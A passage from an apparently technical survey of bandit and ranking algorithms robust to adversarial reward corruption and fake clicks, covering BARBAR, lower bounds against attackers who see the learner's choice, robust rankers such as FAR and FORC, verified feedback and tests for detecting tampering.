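No learner can avoid a loss proportional to C, at least when regret is measured using genuine rewards. Lykouris and colleagues give an example with two arms whose means differ by 1. If the adversary makes the arms look identical for C rounds, the learner can only guess and loses C/2 on average.

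### BARBAR: sampling poor arms less

Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, replace the product of C and 1/Δ_i with a sum. Their algorithm, BARBAR (the last part stands for "Bad Arms get Recourse"), never drops an arm. It works in epochs that get longer and longer:

1. At the start of an epoch, the learner has an estimated gap for every arm. It plans λ / (estimated gap)² pulls of each, where λ = 1024 × log(8L × log₂ T / δ). All estimates start at 1.
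2. In each round of the epoch it draws an arm at random, with probability proportional to the planned pulls.
3. At the end of epoch m it computes new averages from that epoch's rewards alone. Each arm's new estimated gap is its distance below a cautious estimate of the best average, or 2^(−m) if that is larger.

An arm with an estimated gap of 0.2 gets a quarter as many pulls as one with a gap of 0.1, but it always gets some. The learner uses each epoch's rewards once and then discards them, so false data cannot accumulate.

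Suppose the adversary spends C_m in an epoch of N_m rounds. It doesn't know which arm the learner will draw, so it can shift each arm's average by only about C_m / N_m. In the next epoch the learner can seriously overrate only arms whose true gap is of this order. The lower limit on the estimated gap restricts such an arm to λ × 4^m pulls, which is at most 4 × N_m. The arm then costs the learner at most order N_m × (C_m / N_m) = C_m. Adding this up over arms and epochs gives the corruption term in the regret bound of Gupta and colleagues, which is of order

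L × C + sum over inferior arms of (log T / Δ_i) × log((L/δ) × log T).

With a million rounds, ten arms, gaps of 0.20 for all nine inferior arms, δ = 0.05, C = 1,000 and the unstated constants set to one, the layered algorithm's regret bound is about 164 million, although regret cannot exceed 200,000. BARBAR's bound is about 14,900, of which 10,000 is the corruption term. With the other values unchanged, the layered bound exceeds 200,000 once C reaches 2, while BARBAR's stays below it until C is about 19,500.

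Those constants are much larger than one, however. For the ten-article site, λ is about 10,600, so the first epoch takes 106,000 rounds and the second 425,000. No gap is larger than 0.20, so BARBAR's gap estimates all stay at their lower limits of 1/2 and then 1/4, and it shows all ten articles equally often until about round 2.2 million. In a run of a million visitors, it would lose at least 116,000 clicks even without an attack. The theorem describes how regret grows with C, but a site would have to use a much smaller λ, to which the proof would not apply.

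Gupta and colleagues show that BARBAR can incur regret of order L × C, and they leave open whether an algorithm that doesn't know C can avoid the factor L. Tsallis-INF, by Zimmert and Seldin, avoids this factor for expected regret. They designed it for regret of order log T with stochastic rewards and sqrt(LT) with arbitrary ones. Like Exp3, it draws arms at random according to their estimated total losses, but an arm's probability falls as the inverse square of its estimated disadvantage instead of exponentially. After t rounds, an arm with gap Δ_i has a disadvantage of about Δ_i × t, so the algorithm draws it with probability of order 1/(Δ_i² × t). Over the whole run, the arm is therefore pulled order log T / Δ_i² times.

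Wang and colleagues quote the regret of Zimmert and Seldin's algorithm under corruption as of order L × log T / Δ + sqrt(C × log T), where Δ is the smallest gap. The square root should also contain a factor of about L/Δ. Without it, the bound at C = T would, for large L, be lower than the regret of sqrt(LT) that arbitrary rewards can force on any learner. The square root of C is consistent with the loss of C/2 in the two-arm example because Zimmert and Seldin measure regret in the corrupted rewards. Measuring it in the genuine rewards can add as much as 2C, which gives a bound of order L × log T / Δ + C.

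### An adversary who waits for the choice

Layers and BARBAR rely on the adversary choosing its corruption before the learner draws an arm, but the attackers in the earlier sections act afterwards. Suppose the fast layers have already dropped article 1. An attacker who sees article 1 shown then knows that a slower layer is running. If it deletes clicks only at those times, all of its changes reach the slow layer instead of one in 1,024. If BARBAR draws article 1 in 1% of an epoch's rounds, an attacker who waits for those rounds can spoil the article's average with 1% of the corruption that an adversary who chooses beforehand would need.

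Wider confidence intervals still work, because the allowance of C/n doesn't depend on who moves first. Wang and colleagues therefore get the same regret as before,

sum over inferior arms of log T / Δ_i, plus L × C,

against an attacker who sees the chosen arm, provided the learner knows C.

They also prove that the factor L is unavoidable. Consider L problems without noise, where a different arm in each has reward ε and all the others have reward zero. Whenever the learner pulls the rewarding arm, the attacker changes the reward to zero. The budget lasts for C/ε such pulls, and until it runs out the learner cannot tell the L problems apart. After (C/ε) × L/2 rounds, at least half of the arms have had no more than C/ε pulls. If the rewarding arm is one of them, the learner has made about (C/ε) × (L/2 − 1) pulls that lost ε each, a total of C × (L/2 − 1). With ten arms and C = 1,000, that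 is 4,000. An attacker that must commit before the learner chooses an arm uses ε of its budget in every round, so it can hide the rewarding arm for only C/ε rounds and cause a loss of C.

### Robustness requires regret on clean data

A stricter limit applies when the learner doesn't know C. Suppose its expected regret is at most R on every problem with clean feedback. Under the oracle attack with margin ε, the altered rewards are equivalent to clean feedback from another problem, in which each non-target pull loses at least ε. The learner therefore makes at most R/ε such pulls in expectation. If g is the largest gap to the target, the attacker changes the reward by at most g + ε on average for each of these pulls. Setting ε = g keeps the expected total corruption to at most 2R. If R is o(T), the learner spends nearly all its rounds on an inferior target.

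If a learner keeps sublinear regret against every attack of size C, its regret without an attack must be at least order C on some problem. Zuo states a version of this result, as do Wang and colleagues, and it goes back to a 2022 paper on linear contextual bandits by He and colleagues.

Choosing the problem more carefully strengthens the result by a factor of L. In the clean problem, the target's mean is 0.5 and the other L − 1 arms' means are 0.5 − ε. The learner pulls those arms at most R/ε times in total, so at least one of them gets no more than R / (ε × (L − 1)) pulls. If that arm's true mean were instead 0.5 + ε, the attacker could match the clean problem by lowering only that arm's rewards, by a total of about 2R/(L − 1). Resisting a budget of C therefore requires clean regret of order L × C, which is also the order of the clean regret of the learner with wider intervals.

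With bounded rewards, the argument also requires the target's mean to exceed the lowest possible reward by a constant. If the attacker deletes every click on the other articles, the expected number of deletions is at most R × μ_1 / μ_L, or 3R for article 10. The argument fails for a target that nobody clicks, but a learner with a guarantee for all problems must still handle those where the target does get clicks.

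So a learner with clean regret of order log T cannot withstand more than order log T of tampering by an attacker who sees its choices. More generally, if a learner's regret is at most of order T^α + C^β for every C, then β must be at least 1/α. Otherwise, the regret would still be sublinear under an attack budget of C = T^α, which the oracle attack rules out. With α = 1/2, the best possible dependence on C is C².

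### Algorithms for an unknown budget

The simplest way to handle an unknown attack budget C is to widen the intervals as if C were sqrt(T/L). Ignoring logarithms, regret is then of order sqrt(LT) if the attacker's actual budget is below sqrt(T/L), and possibly of order T if it is above. On the ten-article site with a million visitors, this protects against a budget of about 316 but allows regret of order 3,200.

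Wang and colleagues offer two algorithms that degrade more gradually. The first works in phases that double in length. The corruption budget it allows for is capped at sqrt(T/L) at first, then halves from phase to phase. In the late phases this budget is smaller than C, so the attacker may make the algorithm drop the best arm. If this happens in a phase of N rounds, the best surviving arm is at most about L × C / N worse than the dropped one. Only about log₂ C phases remain, with a total length of order C × N, so the loss from dropping the best arm is of order L × C².

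The second algorithm runs about log₂ T copies of the wider-interval learner, with assumed budgets of 2, 4, 8 and so on. A master algorithm learns from the rewards which copy to use. The regret is of order L × C × sqrt(T) with CORRAL as the master, and sqrt(L × C) × T^(2/3) with EXP3.P, a variant of Exp3. The proof applies a theorem about model selection in stochastic problems, but does not explain why that theorem holds when an attacker can spoil the rewards of a good copy only in the rounds when the master picks it.

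In the table, S is the sum of 1/Δ_i over the inferior arms, and all entries leave out constants and logarithms. The last column gives the budget at which the regret bound reaches T and stops being useful.

| Algorithm | Adversary acts | C known? | Clean regret | Regret with budget C | Bound useful up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | Before the draw | No | S | S + L × C × S | T / (L × S) |
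| BARBAR | Before the draw | No | S | S + L × C | T/L |
| Wider intervals | After the draw | Yes | S + L × C | S + L × C | T/L |
| Doubling phases | After the draw | No | sqrt(LT) | sqrt(LT) + L × C² | sqrt(T/L) |
| Copies with CORRAL | After the draw | No | L × sqrt(T) | L × C × sqrt(T) | sqrt(T) / L |
| Copies with EXP3.P | After the draw | No | sqrt(L) × T^(2/3) | sqrt(L × C) × T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) / L |

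The four algorithms that face an attacker who acts after the draw all satisfy the limit, since their clean regret is at least L times the budget they tolerate. For the doubling phases, clean regret equals L times the budget, so no algorithm with the same clean regret can tolerate a budget of a higher order. Layers and BARBAR tolerate far more than the limit would allow for their clean regret, which is possible only because an adversary who commits before the draw can't carry out the oracle attack with a small budget.

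For a million rounds, ten arms and a corruption budget of C = 100, the three regret bounds for an unknown budget are about 103,000 for the doubling phases, 316,000 for EXP3.P and a million for CORRAL. EXP3.P has the best bound for budgets above about T^(4/9), but its bound is worse on clean data.

### The simulations

Wang and colleagues tested these algorithms on ten arms with success rates from 0.9 down to 0.45, over 200,000 rounds. The attacker followed Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB until it had used up a budget of 0, 3,000, 6,000 or 9,000. They report that when the learner knew the budget, UCB, ordinary elimination and the fast and slow copies did badly under attack, while the learners with wider intervals had sublinear regret. When the budget was unknown, the layered algorithm did well without an attack, did poorly at 6,000 and failed at 9,000, where only the algorithm with copies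 and a master kept its regret sublinear.

The known-budget result with a budget of 9,000 can't come from the algorithm as published. If the learner pulls ten arms in turn for 200,000 rounds, each gets 20,000 pulls. To drop an arm, the learner then needs a difference between observed averages of more than 2 × 9,000 / 20,000 = 0.90, plus an allowance for chance. The largest true difference is 0.45, and the attacker's whole budget can add at most another 0.45. The learner would therefore keep pulling all ten arms equally often, and its regret would grow linearly to about 45,000. The simulations presumably used narrower intervals.

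The budgets are also far above what the bounds for an unknown C cover, which for the doubling phases is about sqrt(200,000 / 10) = 141. The attack was designed for UCB, and an attacker who knew the phase schedule or the master's rule could probably do more damage with the same budget. The good results at 9,000 are therefore weak evidence of robustness.

### Smoothed responses

Zuo, whose attacks also act after the learner's choice, asks for a different guarantee. Let OPT be the expected reward from always choosing the best arm, μ_1 × T on the example site. The learner should collect at least

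(1 − ε) × OPT − o(T)

whenever the attacker's budget is o(T), without knowing that budget. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 before and after the attack. Zuo calls 1 − ε the competitive ratio, and the learner can set ε as small as it likes.

The simpler of his two algorithms is epsilon-greedy with a constant exploration probability ε. It chooses each arm other than the one with the highest average reward with probability ρ = ε/L, and the arm with the highest average the rest of the time. It keeps sampling every arm at a steady rate, so tampering that totals o(T) eventually has a negligible effect on every average.

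Recovery may take most of a run, because with ten articles and ε = 0.1, only 1% of visitors see any given article that appears inferior. To keep article 1's average click rate at the runner-up's 0.18, the attacker must delete 0.12 clicks per showing on average. At that rate, 1,000 deletions are enough for about 8,300 showings, which take about 833,000 visitors.

Zuo's simulation used two arms with success rates of 0.5 and 0.2, 100,000 rounds and an attack budget of 1,000. The attacker turned every success of the better arm into a failure until the budget ran out. More exploration helped the learner find the better arm sooner but lowered its reward later. By the same arithmetic as above, the better arm needs about 3,300 pulls before its observed success rate passes the other arm's again. That takes about 33,000 rounds if the learner pulls it in 10% of rounds, and more than the full 100,000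 if it does so in 3%.

His other algorithm, the quantal response, divides each arm's average by the highest average and chooses arms with probability proportional to exp(λ × ratio). It chooses clearly bad arms less often, but this also slows recovery. Guaranteeing a competitive ratio of 0.9 with ten arms requires a λ of at least about 11, so an arm whose average the attacker has pushed to zero gets at most one round in 60,000.

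Both algorithms have linear regret even when nobody attacks. On the example site, constant exploration with ε = 0.1 loses between 0.012 and 0.018 clicks per visitor indefinitely. Zuo defends this by arguing that, for any learner, some attack with a sublinear budget keeps the competitive ratio below 1 by a constant. The trade-off above implies the same, since a learner that resists every budget of o(T) can't have clean regret of o(T). The guarantee is still weak when the arms' click rates are close. If the runner-up's click rate were 0.28, a learner that always chose it would have a competitive ratio of 0.93.

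If a site can put a limit on C, the method that loses fewer clicks on clean data depends on the length of the run. With wider intervals and C = 1,000, the learner loses about 30,000 clicks, mostly before it has dropped the inferior articles. Constant exploration loses less over the first million visitors but more once the run passes two or three million. Under attack, wider intervals do better even in the short run. An attacker with 1,000 deletions can make the exploring learner lose about 100,000 clicks in a million visitors, compared with about 43,000 for the learner with wider intervals.

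## Robust rankers, verified feedback and detection

A learner that chooses one article per visitor can tolerate tampering by widening its confidence intervals. Wider intervals are not enough for a ranker, because under the cascade model a fake click on the fourth item also records false non-clicks for the three items above it. A site can also verify a limited amount of feedback or test its data for signs of tampering.

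### Ranking with a known number of fake users

*Learning Product Rankings Robust to Fake Users* (Golrezaei, Manshadi and colleagues, 2020) studies a shopping site that ranks all L of its products. A real customer reads from the top and stops at the first product she wants to click. After each product she doesn't click, she may leave, with a probability that depends on the position. Because of these exits, the order of the products matters, unlike in the plain cascade model. The site records any click and the last product examined, which it can learn from swipes on a phone, for example. Up to F of the T visitors are fake and may click anything or nothing.

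UCB rankers fail in this setting. With two products, about 760 fake visitors in a million are enough to keep the worse product on top. As in the observation-free attack by Xu and colleagues, the fake visitors first click nothing and then click only the worse product.

The algorithm FAR (Fake-Aware Ranking) knows F. Like TopRank, it stores its comparisons as arrows from worse products to better ones. FAR adds an arrow once the two products' confidence intervals no longer overlap, and the half-width of each interval is

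sqrt(log(2LT/δ) / n) + F/n,

where n is the number of times customers have examined the product and δ = 1/(LT). The second term is the same allowance that Lykouris and colleagues make for a known corruption budget. On the ten-article site with a million visitors, FAR needs about 9,100 observations each of article 1 and the runner-up to tell them apart when F is zero. When F is 1,000, it needs about 34,400.

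FAR builds its ranking from the arrows much as TopRank does, but it breaks ties by putting the product with the fewest observations first, whereas TopRank breaks them at random. A poor product ranked high therefore quickly collects the feedback that shows it is poor. The regret is of order L² × F plus the sum, over all pairs of products, of log(LT) divided by the difference in their click rates. The allowance F/n holds even if the attacker sees the list first, or alters F genuine visits instead of sending fake visitors.

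### Checking comparisons between levels

FORC (Fake-Oblivious Ranking with Cross-Learning) does not need F as an input. Like the layered algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues, it picks level j with probability 2^(−j). Few fake visitors therefore reach the slow levels, where j is high, so a small allowance for them is enough there.

The levels exchange information in both directions:

- When a level adds an arrow, FORC copies it to all the faster levels. If it contradicts a faster level's own arrows, they form a loop, and FORC discards that level's comparisons and those of every level faster still. A fast level can therefore reach a false conclusion, but the conclusion lasts only until a slower level reaches the opposite one.
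- Each level j also uses the feedback from all faster levels, with weight 2^(−j). The site can't choose which products a customer examines, so a slow level might otherwise have little data on the very products that the fast levels misplace. At level 10, the borrowed feedback from 1,000 fake visitors counts as about one fake visitor.

FORC's regret is of order (L² × F + log T) times the same sum over pairs. With ten articles, F = 1,000 and all constants set to one, this expression comes to more than 360 million clicks for a site with a million visitors.

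Golrezaei and colleagues also simulated a site with ten products and two million visitors who looked at four positions. About 20,000 visitors were fake, nearly all among the first 27,000, and they promoted products 6 and 7. A UCB ranker's regret grew in proportion to the number of visitors. FORC did better than FAR, even though FAR was given F. After 50,000 visitors, FORC's fastest level ranked products 6 and 7 at the top. By 150,000, level 4's comparisons showed that product 1 was better than product 6, and the copied arrow led FORC to discard the fastest level's comparisons.

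The theorem doesn't explain this success because it relies on levels slow enough to receive only a few fake visitors. Here that means level 15 and above, and level 15 runs only about 60 times in two million rounds. Level 4 received about 1,200 fake visitors, while its allowance covered about four. Since FORC picks levels at random, fake visitors make up roughly the same share of each level's visitors. Level 4 was right because it was slow enough that, by the time it had enough data to compare the products, about 87% of the visitors had been genuine.

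### Choosing a short list

In *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) consider the plain cascade model, where the site shows K of its L items. They describe their work as the first on robust cascading bandits, although FAR and FORC came earlier. Their ranker keeps a separate list of excluded items for each position. It excludes an item from position k once k other items are clearly better, since the item then can't belong in the top k.

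CascadeRKC knows the corruption budget C, which counts the rounds with altered feedback. It runs this ranker in a fast and a slow copy, as Lykouris and colleagues do for single arms. CascadeRAC doesn't know C and uses their layers instead. The regret of CascadeRAC is of order

K × S × (L × C × log(LT/δ) + log T) × log(LT/δ),

where S is the sum, over the items outside the best K, of one divided by the distance from the Kth-best item's attractiveness. With clean feedback this grows like the square of log T, not like log T as the paper states.

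Xie and colleagues let the attacker see the list before altering the feedback, but their proof assumes that only a fraction 1/C of the altered feedback reaches the slow copy. An attacker who sees the list can save its changes for the rounds when the slow copy is running, as it can with the layers for single arms. With C = 1,000 and a million visitors, the slow copy runs in only about 1,000 rounds, so the attacker could alter the feedback in all of them. FAR's wider intervals would avoid this problem.

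In simulations of a million rounds with 500 items and lists of five, the attacker deleted clicks on everything but its target in the first 10,000 of every 100,000 rounds. CascadeRKC's regret was 2,499, compared with at least 23,290 for each of the four existing algorithms. When all the tampering came in the first 100,000 rounds, CascadeRKC's regret was 68,876, compared with 81,415 for the best existing algorithm.

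These runs provide little evidence of resistance to promotion. The target was the least attractive of the 500 items, with an attractiveness typically about 0.001, and deleting clicks can't make such an item look better than the rest. CascadeRKC's slow copy can't have helped much, because with C anywhere near 100,000 it would run only about a dozen times.

### An additive cost, and why it cannot hold

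In the bounds for CascadeRKC and CascadeRAC, C multiplies S, so tampering adds more regret when items are close in attractiveness. In *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption*, Ghaffari, Sitaraman and colleagues (2025) claim regret of order L × C + L × log T / Δ for their ranker M²UCB-V, where Δ is the smallest gap between the worst of the best K items and any item outside them. The ranker doesn't need to know C, and the attacker chooses its changes after seeing the list.

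That combination is impossible. When each list has one item, the oracle attack makes any learner with logarithmic regret choose a bad arm almost always, yet the claimed bound would keep regret at order log T under that attack.

The ranker's estimates are also fragile at low click rates. M²UCB-V divides an item's feedback into blocks and estimates its click rate from the share of blocks in which most visitors clicked. With blocks of 15 visitors, an item with a click rate of 0.30 gets a majority of clicks in 5% of its blocks, but one with a rate of 0.10 does so in only about one in 30,000. After 300 displays, which make 20 blocks, the estimate for article 10 would almost certainly be zero. If fake clicks produced a majority in one of those blocks, the estimate would rise to 0.30.

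Ghaffari and colleagues nevertheless report 92% less regret than CascadeRAC after 40,000 rounds in what they call representative experiments. CascadeRAC's slow learning probably explains part of this difference, because 40,000 rounds are few for an algorithm that requires clear separation between items.

The table leaves out constants and logarithms. P is the sum, over all pairs of items, of one divided by the difference in their click rates.

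| Ranker | Click model | Budget known? | Does the guarantee hold if the attacker sees the list first? | Regret due to tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR | Cascade with exits | Yes | Yes | L² × F |
| FORC | Cascade with exits | No | Probably for fake visitors, not for altered genuine clicks | L² × F × P |
| CascadeRKC | Cascade | Yes | No | K × L × C × S |
| CascadeRAC | Cascade | No | No | K × L × C × S |
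| M²UCB-V | Cascade | No | Claimed, but impossible | L × C |

The entry for FORC depends on what the budget counts. An attacker who alters genuine clicks can save budget by waiting for a slow level, but one who sends fake visitors can't, because each fake visitor uses up one of the F visits whatever it does.

### Other click models

None of these guarantees covers the position-based model, which Xie and colleagues leave to future work. FAR's approach should also work for this model when the budget is known. PBM-UCB divides an item's clicks by a corrected count Ñ, so C altered clicks can move the item's estimate by at most C/Ñ. In TopRank, one altered visit changes an item's lead over another by at most two, so requiring an extra lead of slightly more than 2C should prevent the false arrows that attack-then-quit relies on.

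*Efficient and Robust Online Learning to Rank in Decentralized Systems* (2026) tests RankGuard, a defence for a ranker that many computers train together, some of them controlled by attackers. The tests use three click models and measure nDCG@10, which scores the top ten results from 0 to 1. When simulated users clicked without noise, the score reached about 0.4 whether attackers controlled none of the computers or half. When users clicked few results, most of them relevant, one attack by half of the computers held the score to about 0.25.

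### Paying for feedback that is certainly genuine

In the model of Rangi and colleagues, the learner can check the true reward in any round, at a penalty. Their simplest algorithm, Secure-ETC, verifies every reward until it has identified the best arm with confidence 1 − 1/T. It then plays that arm for the rest of the run and ignores all further rewards, so no amount of later tampering affects its choices. The expected regret is of order log T times the sum of 1/Δ_i over the inferior arms, where Δ_i is the gap between arm i's mean reward and the best arm's. The expected number of checks is of order log T times the sum of 1/Δ_i².

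If Secure-ETC used active arm elimination on the ten-article site, it would verify between about 42,000 and 80,000 of a million visits, depending on the other articles' click rates. For ten million visits, the number of checks would be only 15% higher. But Secure-ETC eventually commits to one article permanently, which doesn't work for a site whose articles go out of date. Secure-UCB, a second algorithm whose regret and number of checks grow at the same rates, combines verification with UCB's continuing exploration.

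Rangi and colleagues also prove that order log T checks are necessary. If the number of checks grows only as (log T)^c for some fixed c < 1, some attack makes regret grow faster than log T. An attacker with no budget limit can make all unverified rewards uninformative, so the learner has to distinguish the arms from verified rewards alone. By the lower bound of Lai and Robbins, a good learner must show article 10 about 119 times in a million rounds, so it would need to verify at least that many showings.

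The closer the arms are, the more checks the learner needs. With L arms, T rounds, B checks and an attacker who has no budget limit, worst-case regret is at least of order T × sqrt(L/B). For ten arms, a million rounds and 10,000 checks, that is about 32,000, because the learner can't reliably detect differences of around three percentage points. If each check counts as one lost click, the worst-case total loss from regret and checks grows at least like T^(2/3).

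Secure-BARBAR combines B checks with BARBAR. It verifies B/L early pulls of each arm, then limits how far later averages can move from the verified ones. Ignoring logarithms, the tampering adds order

L × min(C, T / sqrt(B/L))

to the regret. The guarantee applies only when the attacker acts before the learner draws an arm. The checks improve on BARBAR only when C is large. For the same B, L and T, the second term in the minimum is about 32,000, and the logarithmic factors in the theorem raise it above a million. For attackers who see the choice, Rangi and colleagues sketch a similar result, but the learner has to know C.

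### What a verified click would be

Rangi and colleagues suggest secure channels or audits. A secure channel, such as a cryptographically signed log, stops an attacker from altering clicks between the web server and the learner. It doesn't stop bots, because their clicks really take place. To guard against bots, the site has to verify the person, for example by using only clicks from long-standing customers or a paid panel. Those people may have different tastes from other visitors, so their clicks could lead the learner to choose a different article as the best.

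Verified non-clicks matter just as much, because many attacks suppress clicks. The site needs to confirm that a real person saw the article and didn't click. It also has to choose which visits to verify without knowing their outcomes, because auditing only recorded clicks would let it remove fake ones but not restore those an attacker deleted. Against the attack that replaces displayed lists, it would also have to check what appeared on the visitor's screen, because the clicks are genuine.

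### Testing whether the data are consistent

The third defence leaves the learner unchanged and looks for signs of tampering. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) uses a test of homogeneity. After each reward, the learner computes the arm's average reward and an interval extending β(N) on either side, where β is the confidence radius used in the attack by Jun and colleagues. Without tampering, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every interval contains its arm's true mean. The learner raises an alarm when an arm's intervals so far have no value in common, so the chance of any false alarm during the run is at most δ.

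This test quickly flags the attack by Jun and colleagues. In the two-article example, article 1's first reward of 0.30 gives an interval from about −0.01 to 0.61. The attacker's first change lowers the average to −0.625, and the new interval runs from about −0.88 to −0.37. The intervals don't overlap, so the learner raises the alarm after the article's second showing. The changes made by Liu and Shroff's attack shrink as its estimates improve, so it also triggers the alarm, within a few dozen showings if noise is ignored. The test also flags the single large injection of fake zeros, which lowers an article's average from 0.80 to 0.30.

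The test can't detect an attack that makes each arm's rewards look consistent from the start. Under the oracle attack, each arm's altered rewards follow a fixed distribution. If an attacker removes every click on an article from its first showing onward, the average is always zero and all the intervals contain zero. Shiliang Zuo's attack can leave an article with one very low reward for billions of rounds, so the learner has no second interval to compare. An outlier check could still catch that reward.

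### When a stealthy attack can succeed

To avoid detection, an attacker must keep an arm's average within β(1) + β(N) of its first recorded reward. Wang and colleagues show that the outcome against UCB and epsilon-greedy depends on the first reward of the first arm the learner tries, if that arm isn't the target. The attacker doesn't know the target's mean at that point, so it can't tell how low this reward needs to be. If the recorded reward exceeds the target's mean by more than β(1), an undetected attack almost certainly fails. Either the learner chooses other arms in a non-negligible share of rounds, or the total change to the rewards grows in proportion to T. If the recorded reward is below the target's mean plus β(1), an attack can succeed with high probability using a total change of order log T, and it raises the alarm with probability at most δ.

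Suppose a site has ten articles whose profits have a standard deviation of 0.1, and δ is 0.05. Then β(1) is 0.36. If the target earns 0.10 on average and the first article earns 0.30, the first reward has to exceed 0.46 to block a stealthy attack. If profits are normally distributed, this happens about 5% of the time. For clicks, where σ = 1/2, β(1) is 1.80. No first reward can exceed the target's mean by that much, so this condition never protects a site that learns from clicks.

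The test protects best when the arms' mean rewards differ by much more than the noise. In the simulations by Wang and colleagues, the means came from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, while each arm's rewards had a standard deviation of only 0.1. The learner usually detected the attack by Jun and colleagues but did not detect the stealthy attack.

Whether a stealthy attack can succeed also depends on the learner. Wang and colleagues prove a similar limit on stealthy attacks for a class of learners whose choices involve little randomness, though the first reward must now exceed the target's mean by more than 2β(1). They also construct randomised learners with logarithmic regret against which a stealthy attack almost always succeeds, whatever the first reward is.

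They suggest that the learner could restart its estimates after an alarm, but don't study how it should respond. If it does restart, an attacker who only wants to cause losses could set off alarms to keep it from ever finishing its exploration. Genuine changes can also set off the alarm, for example when readers lose interest in yesterday's news.
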